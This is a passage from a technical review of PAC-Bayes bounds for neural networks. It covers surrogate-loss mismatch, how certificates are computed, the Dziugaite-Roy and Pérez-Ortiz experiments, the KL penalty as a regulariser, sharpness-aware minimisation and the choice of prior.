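The surrogate for the error count is based on cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the right label. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues replace p by 10⁻⁵ whenever it is smaller, which caps the loss at log(100,000) ≈ 11.5, and then divide the loss by 11.5. They found that a minimum probability above 0.01 distorted the loss and raised the training loss.

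The rescaled surrogate loss is much smaller than the error rate. A network that gives each of ten digits a probability of 0.1 has a surrogate loss of 2.3/11.5 = 0.2, but it is wrong 90% of the time. In the data-free quadratic run from the previous section, the surrogate loss was 0.0277 and the training error was 0.0951, 3.4 times as high. A better fit to the data therefore lowers the surrogate loss by less than a third as much as the error rate, but the complexity K rises by the same amount whichever loss is in the bound. As a result, training on the surrogate stops too close to the prior to give a good certificate on the error rate.

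Two sets of runs with the quadratic objective show the effect. García-Pérez et al. and Pérez-Ortiz et al. both trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 600 units on MNIST, using data-free priors. García-Pérez et al. minimised the training objective better, with a surrogate-loss certificate of 0.171 against 0.203, but their error-rate certificate was much worse, at 0.425 against 0.316. Their network had hardly left the prior, and its training error was still 30%.

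García-Pérez and colleagues correct the mismatch inside the gradient. When they plotted the error rate against the surrogate loss during a run, the points lay close to a straight line through the origin, so that error rate ≈ m × surrogate loss. They estimate m as the ratio of two rolling averages. The gradient of the exact bound then becomes

[B(1 − B)/(B − L̂)] · (C · m · ∂L̂ₛ/∂θ + ∂K/∂θ),

where L̂ₛ is the surrogate loss, and L̂, B and C all refer to the error rate. The correction multiplies the pull of the data by m, about 3.5 in these runs. They applied the same idea to the closed forms.

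| Objective | Certificate before | Certificate after | KL per example before | KL per example after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.425 | 0.345 | 0.033 | 0.083 |
| RTS | 0.335 | 0.329 | 0.065 | 0.164 |
| Exact inversion | 0.356 | 0.325 | 0.052 | 0.136 |

On MNIST, RTS had the best certificate for the 0-1 loss before the correction. It is looser than the exact inversion, but it happens to give the KL term too little weight, which partly cancels the mismatch. After the correction, the exact inversion leads by 0.004, which is within the spread over ten random seeds. The certificates for the surrogate loss got worse for all three objectives, as expected. The correction clearly works on these baselines, but they were weak. The best corrected value, 0.325, is still above the 0.316 that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reached in 2021 with an uncorrected objective and a grid search that selected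 runs by the 0-1 certificate.

Clerico and colleagues remove the surrogate altogether. Their starting point is that L̂(Q) for the 0-1 loss does have a useful gradient, since a small shift of Q changes how often a random network errs. Only the estimate from a single sampled network is flat. So they sample the hidden layers and treat the last layer exactly. Given the hidden activations h, the outputs are sums of independent Gaussian weights, so each output i is Gaussian with

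- mean Mᵢ = Σⱼ μᵢⱼhⱼ + the mean of the bias,
- variance Vᵢ = Σⱼ σᵢⱼ²hⱼ² + the variance of the bias.

With two classes and true label 1, the probability of an error is Φ((M₂ − M₁)/√(V₁ + V₂)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. This probability changes smoothly with every mean and width. If M₁ exceeds M₂ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, it is Φ(−1) = 0.159. No such formula exists for more than two classes, so Clerico and colleagues draw the outputs for the wrong labels and compute the exact probability that the output for the right label falls below the largest of them. This gives an unbiased estimate of both the error and its gradient.

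On MNIST, with a data-free prior and a four-layer convolutional network, this lowered the certificate for every objective: from 0.192 to 0.145 for the classic objective, from 0.159 to 0.138 for the quadratic, from 0.161 to 0.135 for λ and from 0.150 to 0.136 for the exact inversion. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had reported 0.2165 for nearly the same network. Clerico and colleagues' own surrogate runs already reached 0.150, with objectives and KL weights that the earlier experiments had not tried, so removing the surrogate accounts for only the last 0.015 of the improvement, from 0.150 to 0.135.

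The method needs independent Gaussian weights in the last layer, and it has trouble early in training on deep networks. With a 15-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it barely reduced the objective until Clerico and colleagues pretrained the means with ordinary cross-entropy.

### Computing the certificate

After training, Q is fixed and the loss no longer needs a gradient, so the certificate can use the 0-1 loss directly. The KL term comes from the formula, but L̂(Q), the average training error over networks drawn from Q, can only be estimated.

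Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, like Dziugaite and Roy before them, draw m = 150,000 weight vectors from Q, run each resulting network on the training data, and average the errors. This average may by chance be too low. Each sampled network has a training error between 0 and 1, and the mean of these errors over Q is L̂(Q), so the situation is that of a held-out test set, with draws of weights in the role of test examples. With probability at least 1 − δ′ over the draws,

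L̂(Q) ≤ kl⁻¹(average, log(2/δ′)/m).

The PAC-Bayes-kl bound then takes this upper limit in place of L̂(Q):

L(Q) ≤ kl⁻¹( kl⁻¹(average, log(2/δ′)/m), K ).

The substitution is safe because kl⁻¹ increases with its first argument, so overstating the training error can only raise the final number. The total chance of failure is at most δ + δ′, so with δ = 0.025 and δ′ = 0.01, the certificate holds with probability at least 0.965.

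For the data-free quadratic run the steps are:

1. The KL term is 0.1383 nats per example, and log(2√n/δ)/n adds 0.0002, so K = 0.1385.
2. The average error over the sampled networks is about 0.0926. (Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues print 0.0951, and their certificate follows from that figure only if it already includes the allowance for sampling.)
3. The allowance is log(200)/150,000 = 0.000035, and inverting the divergence raises 0.0926 to 0.0951.
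4. Inverting again with K = 0.1385 gives 0.3155.

Sampling therefore adds a quarter of a percentage point to the bound, and the KL term adds 22 points. The third step would give about 0.102 with 10,000 draws and about 0.125 with 1,000.

Keeping the allowance small takes a lot of computing time. Running 150,000 networks on 60,000 images means 9 billion classifications, compared with 6 million during 100 passes of training. Clerico and colleagues call the evaluation extremely time-consuming, and they used 10,000 draws while comparing settings and 150,000 only for the final values. The time is manageable for a small fully connected network, and García-Pérez and colleagues report a few minutes per run on one graphics card.

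In *Self-Certified Deep Metric Learning with N-Tuple Losses* (2026), Meggison, Zhou and Kabán apply this recipe to networks that learn which images resemble each other. Their training examples are tuples of N images. Because tuples share images, they are not independent, so the bound uses n/N as the number of examples. For tuples of three, they report a test accuracy of 82.8% and a certificate of 0.21. For tuples of six, the accuracy is 59.1%, an error of about 41%, but the certificate is 0.23. A valid certificate on the error rate would almost never be so far below the observed error. The reported certificate probably bounds the surrogate loss instead, and a certificate holds only for the loss whose average was used to compute it.

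### The experiments of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues

Much of the evidence on this method comes from the 2021 journal version of the Pérez-Ortiz experiments. These are the conditions of those runs.

| Element | Choice |
|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 training and 10,000 test images; a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 600 units, and a convolutional network with four layers |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 training and 10,000 test images; convolutional networks with 9, 13 and 15 layers and about 6, 10 and 13 million parameters |
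| Objectives | classic, quadratic, λ, and a weighted sum L̂ + η·KL/n from earlier work on Bayesian networks; ERM for comparison |
| Priors | data-free, or centred on weights trained on half of the data (on CIFAR-10 half or 70%) |
| Optimiser | stochastic gradient descent with momentum, batches of 250, 100 passes over the data |
| Prior scale | 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 or 0.1 |
| Learning rate and momentum | 0.001, 0.005 or 0.01; 0.95 or 0.99 |
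| Certificate | PAC-Bayes-kl by numerical inversion, δ = 0.025, δ′ = 0.01, 150,000 draws |

For every objective with a KL term, including the weighted sum, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues chose the settings that gave the lowest certificate on the 0-1 loss. The ERM networks have no useful certificate, so they tuned those on validation images kept out of training, 2,400 for MNIST and 2,500 for CIFAR-10. ERM was therefore tuned for accuracy and the other methods for tight certificates, which matters when comparing their test errors. Each method yielded up to three predictors: the randomised network, the mean network, and an *ensemble*, the majority vote of 100 networks drawn from Q.

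Choosing a prior scale by comparing certificates requires a small correction, because the prior then depends on the data. Choosing a learning rate this way needs no correction if the prior stays the same. With C candidate priors, the standard correction is to divide δ by C, which adds log C to the KL term. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues left this out of their certificates but showed that it is negligible, since even 42 million candidates would add only 0.0006 to K.

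A more noticeable flaw is that the published certificates for data-dependent priors are probably slightly too low. On MNIST, half of the 60,000 training examples are used to train the prior, which leaves 30,000 for the bound. With 30,000 examples, the convolutional network trained with the quadratic objective, which has a training error of 0.0127, would have a certificate of at least 0.0157 even if the KL term were zero. The published value is 0.0155, which is consistent with a calculation that used all 60,000 examples.

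### The experiment of 2017

Dziugaite and Roy wanted to explain why ordinary training generalises at all when a network has many more weights than examples, rather than to train better networks. They hypothesised that gradient descent finds good solutions only where a large volume of solutions that are almost as good surrounds them. If so, a broad Q around the trained weights should have a low training error and a moderate KL term, and the bound should fall below the trivial limit.

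Dziugaite and Roy (2017) turned MNIST into a two-class problem, the digits 0 to 4 against 5 to 9, with 55,000 training images. They trained fully connected networks in the ordinary way for 20 passes, which brought the training error to almost zero. Then they placed the mean of Q at the trained weights and minimised the classic bound over all means and widths together, with a logistic loss in place of the error count. They centred the prior on the random initial weights, not on zero. This second stage ran for 200,000 steps, each using the whole training set.

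They also trained the prior's variance, which the theorem allows only if the bound includes an extra term. They restricted the final variance to the values 0.1·e^(−j/100) for j = 1, 2, 3, …, and gave the j-th value a share 6/(π²j²) of δ. These shares add up to δ, so the bound holds for all the values at once. At the variance where optimisation started, j is about 370 and the extra term is about 12 nats, which is small compared with a KL term of several thousand.

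| Hidden layers × units | Parameters | Test error, ordinary training | Test error, randomised network | KL term (nats) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 600 | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| 1 × 1,200 | 943,000 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 5,977 | 17.9% |
| 2 × 300 | 326,000 | 1.5% | 3.4% | 5,791 | 17.0% |
| 2 × 600 | 832,000 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 6,534 | 18.6% |
| 2 × 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
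| 3 × 600 | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
| 1 × 600, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | 201,131 | vacuous |

These were the first bounds better than guessing for networks with far more weights than training examples. Bounds based on network capacity were much weaker, since the best known upper limits on the VC dimension, a standard measure of capacity, ran from 26 million to 187 million. Still, a Chernoff bound from held-out images gave about 3%, so the PAC-Bayes bounds were five to seven times as large. They also grew with the size of the network, although the test error did not. Minimising the bound roughly doubled the test error, from about 1.6% for the trained networks to about 3.4% for the randomised ones.

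The run with random labels is a check that the bound does not certify memorisation. Ordinary training drove the error on random labels below 1%. Minimising the bound from there raised the training error only to 11%, left more than three nats per example in the KL term, and gave a bound of 1.352. Setting Q equal to the prior would have given a much lower bound of about 0.51, with a training error of 50% and a KL term of zero, but gradient descent did not get there from the memorised solution.

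With true labels, the original trained weights stayed well inside the region that Q covers, while with random labels the solution moved a long way. Dziugaite and Roy took this as support for the hypothesis that a large volume of good solutions surrounds the trained weights. The evidence comes from networks trained on one easy task, and they wrote that the next question is whether gradient descent finds such regions in general.

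### From the randomised network to a single one

The mean network tends to have a lower test error than the randomised one, but none of these certificates covers it. In the data-free quadratic run on MNIST, the test error was 5.6% for the mean network and 9.2% for the randomised one. Researchers have tried several ways of extending the guarantee to a single network.

*Disintegrated* bounds apply to one network drawn from Q once and then kept. Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures*, quote a simple version that Rivasplata and colleagues derived in 2020. With probability at least 1 − δ over both the training set and the draw of w from Q,

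L(w) ≤ L̂(w) + √( (log(Q(w)/P(w)) + log(2√n/δ)) / 2n ).

This is the classic bound with the KL term replaced by the log ratio at the one network drawn. The KL term is the average of that log ratio over Q, and for large networks the log ratio of a single draw is close to the average. If only the means have moved from the prior, the log ratio has a standard deviation of √(2·KL). For a KL term of 8,300 nats, as in the quadratic run, that is 129 nats, or 1.6%. The complexity term for a single draw is therefore hardly larger than for the randomised network.

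The guarantee holds only for the Q that one fixed training procedure returns, so comparing several procedures needs an allowance like the one for several priors. The network must also be drawn at random from Q. The mean network is not a typical draw, since in a space with a million dimensions almost every draw lies far from the mean. *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* gives bounds of this kind that gradient descent can minimise directly. *Generalisation under gradient descent via deterministic PAC-Bayes* (2022) gives a bound for networks that have no random weights and are trained by standard gradient descent.

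Another way is to let the networks in Q vote. If the majority vote gets an example wrong, at least half of the probability in Q is on networks that get it wrong, so the error of the vote is at most twice the error of the randomised network. For the quadratic run, this bounds the error of the full vote at 63%. The observed error for a vote of 100 networks drawn from Q was 5.7%.

In 2022, Biggs and Guedj used this inequality in *Non-Vacuous Generalisation Bounds for Shallow Neural Networks* to certify a deterministic network. If a hidden unit outputs the sign of w·x, where w is Gaussian with mean u and unit variance, its average output is erf(u·x/(√2·‖x‖)), a smooth S-shaped function. A deterministic network with this activation function is therefore the average of randomised networks with sign activations, and with two classes its prediction is exactly their majority vote. With more classes,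 the match is approximate and the bound needs a small extra assumption.

On MNIST with ten classes, the network had a test error of 4.6%. The bound on that error was 77%, or 49% with a data-dependent prior. With two classes, the data-free bound was 84%, which is higher than the error rate of random guessing. The construction works only for networks with a single hidden layer.

The most direct attack on the mean network is the method of Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*. Write w̄ for the mean of Q. Adding and subtracting terms turns a bound on the randomised network into

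L(w̄) ≤ L̂(w̄) + penalty + [ (L(w̄) − L(Q)) − (L̂(w̄) − L̂(Q)) ],

where the penalty is the usual one with the KL term. The bracket compares two differences between the mean network and the randomised network, one on new data and one on the training data. One can measure the difference on the training data. To limit how far it can stray from the difference on new data, Lemire Paquin and colleagues use the first and second derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. If the outputs change gently around w̄, the bracket is small, and the limit on it shrinks as 1/√n. The argument needs a smooth loss and smooth activation functions. Unlike earlier arguments, it does not rest on margins, the amounts by which the right label's score beats the others, so the loss in the bound can be the one that training minimises.

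This bound is not yet useful in practice, because for a network with one hidden layer on MNIST it equals 1 at the true sample size, as does a margin bound by Biggs and Guedj. To compare the two, Lemire Paquin and colleagues put 6 billion or 100 billion into the formulas as the number of examples. With these inflated sample sizes, their bound grew more slowly with the width of the network than the margin bound did, in proportion to width^0.27 rather than width^0.76 at one learning rate, while the test error fell slightly. Even these figures are optimistic, because the calculations used the largest derivatives seen during training instead of worst-case values. A usable guarantee for the mean network still requires a held-out test set.

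## How the KL term regularises the network

All the training objectives charge for KL divergence, and they differ only in the price. At any single step, each of them moves the weights in the same direction as gradient descent on the plain sum

L̂(Q) + w · KL(Q||P),

where w is the KL weight. For the λ objective, w is 1/(λn), so 10,000 examples and λ = 1 give w = 0.0001. The other objectives reset w whenever L̂ and K change. If w stays fixed, one can work out by hand what the penalty does to a single weight. From here on w is always this number, and W is a weight, or a vector of weights, drawn from Q.

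### Weight decay and a price for precision

Let s be the prior scale, which the training algorithm called σ₀. For each weight, the KL formula given there splits into a part with the mean μ and a part with the standard deviation σ:

(μ − μ₀)²/(2s²) + ½ · [σ²/s² − 1 − log(σ²/s²)].

The part of the KL term that contains μ depends only on how far the mean has moved from the prior's centre, μ₀. It adds (w/s²)·(μ − μ₀) to the gradient. This is weight decay with coefficient w/s², except that it pulls each weight towards its random initial value instead of towards zero.

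The pull can be very strong. With 60,000 examples, λ = 1 and s = 0.03, one of the scales in the grid of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, the coefficient is 0.0185. Their loss is cross-entropy divided by 11.5, so the equivalent coefficient for ordinary cross-entropy is about 0.21. When Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) tuned weight decay for ordinary training in *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds*, they searched between 0.0001 and 0.01. Even at s = 0.1, the largest scale in Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' grid, the equivalent coefficient would be 0.019.

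The part of the KL term that depends on σ is zero when σ = s. For σ much smaller than s it is roughly log(s/σ) − ½, so halving the noise σ adds about log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, or one bit. This matches the description-length idea from the 1990s, in which one more bit is needed to write down one more binary digit of the weight.

### What the noise does to the loss

The KL term makes small noise expensive, and the loss makes large noise expensive. Write W = μ + σV, as in the training algorithm, and expand the loss to second order around μ:

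L̂(μ + σV) ≈ L̂(μ) + g·σV + ½·h·σ²V²,

where g is the slope and h the curvature (the second derivative) at μ. On average V is 0 and V² is 1, so the slope drops out and

average loss ≈ L̂(μ) + ½σ²h.

With many weights, one adds up ½σ²h over all of them. The cross terms vanish because the weights vary independently.

The valley in the description of the training algorithm had slopes of 2 and −2 at points 0.12 to either side of μ = 0.50. Its curvature is therefore 4/0.24 ≈ 16.7, and noise with σ = 0.10 raises the average loss by about 0.083. In a flat stretch with a curvature of 0.01, the same noise would add only 0.00005.

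Zhang and colleagues use the expansion to explain why the mean network tends to do better than the randomised one. Near a minimum the curvature is mostly positive, so noise usually increases the loss. They offer this as an intuition because the expansion is approximate and the curvature of the true risk is unknown.

Without the KL term, gradient descent would shrink σ to zero wherever the curvature is positive, and training would become empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The logarithm in the KL term prevents this. Zhang and colleagues describe the objective as the training loss plus noise injection and weight decay, with the strength of both learned during training.

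### The best mean and the best noise for one weight

Suppose the loss is exactly quadratic in one weight, with its minimum at m and curvature h. The objective for this weight is

½h(μ − m)² + ½hσ² + w · [(μ − μ₀)²/(2s²) + ½(σ²/s² − 1 − log(σ²/s²))].

Setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero gives ½h + ½w(1/s² − 1/σ²) = 0, or

1/σ² = 1/s² + h/w.

Setting the derivative with respect to μ to zero gives

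μ = μ₀ + a·(m − μ₀), where a = h / (h + w/s²).

For each weight, the posterior mean moves a fraction a of the way from the prior's centre to the loss minimum. The best posterior variance σ² is (1 − a)·s², where s² is the prior variance, so it is smaller than the prior variance by the same fraction a. The value of a depends on how the loss curvature h compares with the weight-decay coefficient w/s².

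If s = 0.1, h = 0.01 and w = 0.0001, then w/s² is also 0.01, so a is one half and the mean moves halfway from the initial weight to the loss minimum. The variance falls from 0.01 to 0.005, so σ is about 0.071. The noise part of the KL term is ½·(0.5 − 1 + 0.693), or about 0.1 nat. The mean part depends on how far the mean moves. If the loss minimum is 0.2 from the initial weight, the mean moves 0.1, which adds 0.5 nat.

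The table keeps s and w and changes only the curvature.

| Curvature h | Share of the way to the minimum | Best σ | Noise part of the KL term (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.100 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 0.0995 | 0.00002 |
| 0.01 | 50% | 0.071 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 99% | 0.010 | 1.81 |
| 100 | 99.99% | 0.001 | 4.11 |

A weight with curvature near zero hardly affects the loss, so the KL penalty returns its mean to μ₀ and its noise to s, where the weight adds nothing to the KL term. A million weights with a curvature of 0.0001 would add about 25 nats through their noise, while a million with a curvature of 0.01 would add about 97,000. The KL term therefore depends more on how many weights the data constrain than on how many the network has.

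The noise in Zhang and colleagues' trained networks roughly followed this pattern. The last few layers had smaller variances than the middle ones. In residual networks, the skip connections, which carry a signal past a block of layers, also had smaller variances than the layers next to them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that layers with more influence on the output get less noise. But they also trained a separate prior scale s for each layer, and the best σ depends on s as well as on the curvature h, so curvature may not be the only reason.

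In another experiment, they minimised the bound, then fixed the learned noise, dropped the KL term and continued to train the means on the noisy loss. Without this second stage, the test accuracy of two networks on CIFAR-10 was about 10 percentage points lower, so the full penalty had held the means too close to their starting values. The learned noise was itself useful. When they cut the first stage to 10 passes over the data, too few to learn the noise properly, the accuracy of one network on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, fell from about 67% to 64%.

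### Why the objective favours flat minima

If one puts the best σ back into the objective, the total price of curvature for one weight, in added loss and KL together, comes to

½ · w · log(1 + h·s²/w).

This penalty always increases with the curvature h, so of two solutions that fit the data equally well and lie equally far from the prior's centre, the flatter one has the lower objective. The penalty grows only logarithmically, because the noise on a weight can be smaller in a sharper valley. If σ were fixed, the penalty would be ½σ²h, proportional to the curvature.

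Geometrically, the same preference favours a Q that covers a large region of weight space, because the KL term contains the logarithms of the σ's and their product is proportional to the region's volume. Dziugaite and Roy describe a 1997 algorithm of this kind by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, which lowers the training error while enlarging a connected region of weight space in which all networks classify similarly and about equally well.

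Flatness alone is a poor guide to generalisation. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive inputs on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. In such a network, multiplying all the weights of one layer by 10 and dividing those of the next by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged. In 2017 Dinh and colleagues used such rescalings to change a network's sharpness greatly without changing the function it computes.

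The KL term is harder to lower by rescaling the weights. Consider two weights in successive layers, both equal to 1, with a prior centred at zero. Rescaling them to 10 and 0.1 divides the curvature for the larger weight by 100 and multiplies the curvature for the smaller one by 100. If both curvatures are still well above w/s², the logarithmic parts of the KL term add up to almost the same total as before. However, the mean part, which measures distance from the prior, rises from 1/s² to about 50/s², so rescaling increases the KL term.

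### The best possible Q, and what a Gaussian misses

So far Q has been a Gaussian with independent weights. If Q may be any distribution and w is fixed, the exact minimiser is the reweighted prior from the alternating procedure of Thiemann and colleagues. Its name is the *Gibbs distribution*:

Q*(W) = P(W) · exp(−L̂(W)/w) / Z, where Z = E_P[exp(−L̂(W)/w)].

The change of measure in the proof of the theorem rests on the same reweighting, and here it gives

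L̂(Q) + w·KL(Q||P) = w·KL(Q||Q*) − w·log Z.

Only the first term on the right depends on Q, and it is zero exactly when Q = Q*.

Suppose there are two networks with prior probability 0.5 each and training losses of 0.02 and 0.04. Under Q* with w = 0.01, the network with the lower loss is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as the other, so their probabilities are 88% and 12%. Q* approaches the prior as w grows and concentrates on the networks with the lowest training loss as w shrinks.

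If the loss is plain cross-entropy and w = 1/n, the factor exp(−L̂(W)/w) is the likelihood of the training labels, and Q* is the Bayesian posterior. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues divide the cross-entropy by 11.5. With w = 1/n, this raises the likelihood to the power 1/11.5, so each example counts for less than a tenth of what it would under Bayes' rule.

In physics, temperature plays the role of w. Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, use the same objective to model stochastic training in general. To make the mathematics tractable, they assume that the temperature falls during training and that the distribution over weights moves smoothly from the initial one towards the minimisers of the loss. They use this assumption to predict statistical properties of trained networks.

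Z is intractable to compute for a large network, so in practice Q stays Gaussian, and a Gaussian with independent weights cannot reproduce several features of Q*.

- **Dependence between weights.** If the loss depends only on the sum of two weights, their difference can vary freely. Q* is then a long ridge. Independent Gaussians have to be narrow in both weights, because a large change in either one alone spoils the sum.
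- **Several equivalent solutions.** Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, gives the same function. With a symmetric prior, Q* gives every such copy equal probability, whereas a Gaussian settles on one.
- **Curved valleys.** Under the rescaling of two layers, the equivalent networks lie along a curve, and a Gaussian can cover only a short, nearly straight piece of it.

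Dziugaite and Roy proposed two remedies. One is to find small groups of strongly dependent weights and train their covariances too. The other is to use a local Gibbs distribution, an idea from Entropy-SGD, a training method by Chaudhari and colleagues. Entropy-SGD seeks weights for which the average of exp(−loss) over a Gaussian centred on them is large. This average is Z for a prior with the same centre, so the method directly favours a large volume of good solutions. But this prior depends on the data because it follows the trained weights, so Entropy-SGD does not give a certificate without further work.

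### Sharpness-aware minimisation

The best-known practical method to come out of these ideas, SAM, trains a single network and keeps no distribution over weights. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) derives the SAM objective from a PAC-Bayes bound in four steps.

1. They take the classic bound with a Gaussian Q centred on the trained weights μ, with the same σ for each of the k weights, and a Gaussian prior centred at zero.
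2. The best prior variance would be σ² + ‖μ‖²/k, but it depends on the trained weights. They therefore fix a fine grid of variances in advance, as Dziugaite and Roy did, and use the nearest one. The KL term is then at most ½·[1 + k·log(1 + ‖μ‖²/(kσ²))].
3. In high dimensions nearly all Gaussian noise vectors have about the same length. With probability at least 1 − 1/√n, the noise lies inside a ball of radius ρ = σ(√k + √log n). They replace the average loss under the noise by the largest loss in this ball.
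4. They assume that adding noise to the weights does not lower the risk, so the risk of the randomised network is at least the risk of the mean network. They expect this to hold for a fully trained network, but not for arbitrary weights.

For large k, the result is approximately

L(μ) ≤ max L̂(μ + ε) + √( (k·log(1 + ‖μ‖²/ρ²) + 4·log(n/δ) + …) / (n − 1) ),

where the maximum runs over all perturbations ε with length at most ρ, and the dots stand for smaller logarithmic terms.

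This bound gives no useful guarantee for the networks on which people use it. WideResNet-28-10, one of the networks Foret and colleagues tested, has about 36 million weights, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. With ρ = 0.05, the value they used, the bound exceeds 1 once the length of the weight vector passes about 0.002. A trained network's weight vector is thousands of times longer than that. Foret and colleagues replace the square-root term with ordinary weight decay, noting that the term's form owes much to the details of the proof.

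The remaining objective is the largest loss in the ball, plus weight decay. Each step computes the gradient g at μ, moves uphill to μ + ρ·g/‖g‖, computes the gradient there, and uses this second gradient to update μ. A step therefore takes two gradient computations instead of one.

Switching from the average loss under perturbation to the maximum changes which curvature is penalised. At a minimum, Gaussian noise of typical length ρ raises the loss by about ½ρ² times the average curvature over all directions, whereas the worst perturbation of that length raises it by about ½ρ² times the largest curvature. In one network, SAM reduced the largest curvature from about 24 to 1.0.

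SAM lowered the test error in nearly all the experiments. A WideResNet on CIFAR-10 went from 2.2% to 1.6%, and a 152-layer residual network on ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, went from 20.3% to 18.4%. Ordinary training got up to twice as many passes over the CIFAR data to make up for SAM's extra computation. The gap was largest when 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels were replaced with random ones. Ordinary training then reached 26% accuracy on clean test images, and SAM reached 78%.

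### Does the bound explain why SAM works?

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, argue that the PAC-Bayes theorem does not fully explain why SAM works. The theorem uses one perturbation for the whole training set, but in practice SAM finds a separate perturbation for each small batch of m examples. Foret and colleagues had already found that smaller values of m gave better networks.

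Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared three ways of perturbing the weights on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100: random noise, one worst-case perturbation for all the training data, and a separate worst-case perturbation for every 128 examples. Only the last one lowered the test error substantially, but a bound built on it is the loosest of the three. The average loss under noise is roughly the smallest of the three loss terms. The maximum over one shared ball is larger, and separate maxima for every batch are larger still, because each perturbation is chosen to maximise the loss on its own batch.

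They also found flatter networks that generalised worse. All the networks in this comparison fitted the training data perfectly and used the same weight decay. SAM with batches of 1,024 found a flatter minimum than ordinary training with batches of 128, but its test error was higher, at 6.80% against 6.17% on CIFAR-10 and 28.31% against 25.06% on CIFAR-100. Solving the inner maximisation more accurately did not help, and small m still helped without batch normalisation, so they ruled out both as explanations for the benefit of small m. They argue instead that small m steers gradient descent towards better solutions, which they prove for a simple class of linear networks.

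The objection about m is convincing, and it means that SAM's PAC-Bayes bound inspired the method but does not explain why it works. The objection is weaker against PAC-Bayes training in general. A bound far above 1 cannot be expected to rank networks. The networks that were flatter but worse are counterexamples to flatness alone, whereas a PAC-Bayes bound combines flatness with distance from the prior.

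Theorists have nevertheless continued to build on the bound. *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) applies it repeatedly to data whose distribution shifts in stages, and obtains a new bound with one term for average sharpness and another for the size of the weights. The new bound is loose because the original is. Lemire Paquin and colleagues instead turn the flatness terms of their 2026 bound for the mean network into a regulariser, built from the first and second derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. For networks with batch normalisation, they first merge the normalisation into the neighbouring weights and differentiate with respect to the merged weights. The scale of the raw weights has no effect on the output of these networks, so derivatives with respect to the raw weights would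 mean little.

Early tests of whether flatness and complexity together account for generalisation were discouraging. In 2019 Jiang and colleagues trained over 10,000 networks and checked how well various measures ranked them by generalisation. Two measures that combined sharpness and weight norm in a single PAC-Bayes formula scored 0.360 and 0.398, where 1 is perfect agreement, and leaving out the norm made little difference to the scores.

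Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, doubted the fixed formula for combining sharpness and complexity. They compared only pairs of networks in which one had both lower sharpness and lower complexity, and counted how often that network still had the larger gap between test and training loss. With well-chosen measures, the two quantities together explained the gaps well across many architectures, datasets and optimisers. Sharpness measured with sizeable perturbations often explained the gaps much better than curvature at a point, which could fail altogether. This fits the PAC-Bayes objective, in which L̂(Q) is the loss under noise of Q's actual size and the second-order expansion only approximates that loss.

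Cheng and colleagues' results give less support to the other half of the penalty. Complexity measured on the network's outputs was a more robust guide to generalisation than measures computed from the weights, and a KL divergence between distributions over weights is one of the latter. They also warn that a good regulariser may not be a good explanation of generalisation. Weight decay often lowers the test error, for example, but rescaling can change the weight norm without changing any predictions. In some of their settings, even the measures that worked best elsewhere did not fully explain the differences in generalisation.

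## The prior

The prior enters the bound only through the KL term, but with a data-free prior that term makes up most of the certificate. In the data-free quadratic run on MNIST, the KL term accounted for 22 of the certificate's 32 percentage points. The theorem holds for any P that does not depend on the data used to compute the bound, so placing P closer to where training will end can lower the certificate.

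### The best prior one could choose

Suppose the training procedure is fixed, so that each dataset S leads to a particular posterior Q(S). One can then ask which prior gives the smallest KL term on average over all the datasets one might have drawn. Langford and Blum raised this question in 2003. The answer is the average posterior, P* = E[Q(S)], because

E[KL(Q(S)||P)] = E[KL(Q(S)||P*)] + KL(P*||P),

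and only the last term depends on P. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, call P* the *oracle prior*, because computing it would require knowing the distribution of the data.

The formula splits the KL term into two parts. KL(P*||P) measures how badly the prior is placed. The other part measures how much the trained weights vary from one dataset to the next, and no prior fixed without data can remove it. For example, suppose a single weight ends training near 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across datasets, and the prior's scale is 0.1. If the prior is centred at 0, the mean part of the KL term averages (0.25 + 0.01)/0.02 = 13 nats. Centring the prior at 0.5 reduces that average to 0.5 nats.

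### The centre

Dziugaite and Roy found in 2017 that centring the prior on the random initial weights w₀ gave much better bounds than centring it at zero. Zero is a natural choice by symmetry, since before training there is no reason to expect a weight to be positive rather than negative. But gradient descent starts from w₀, so the final weights are w₀ plus whatever training added. With a prior centred at zero, the bound penalises both parts, although w₀ contains no information about the data.

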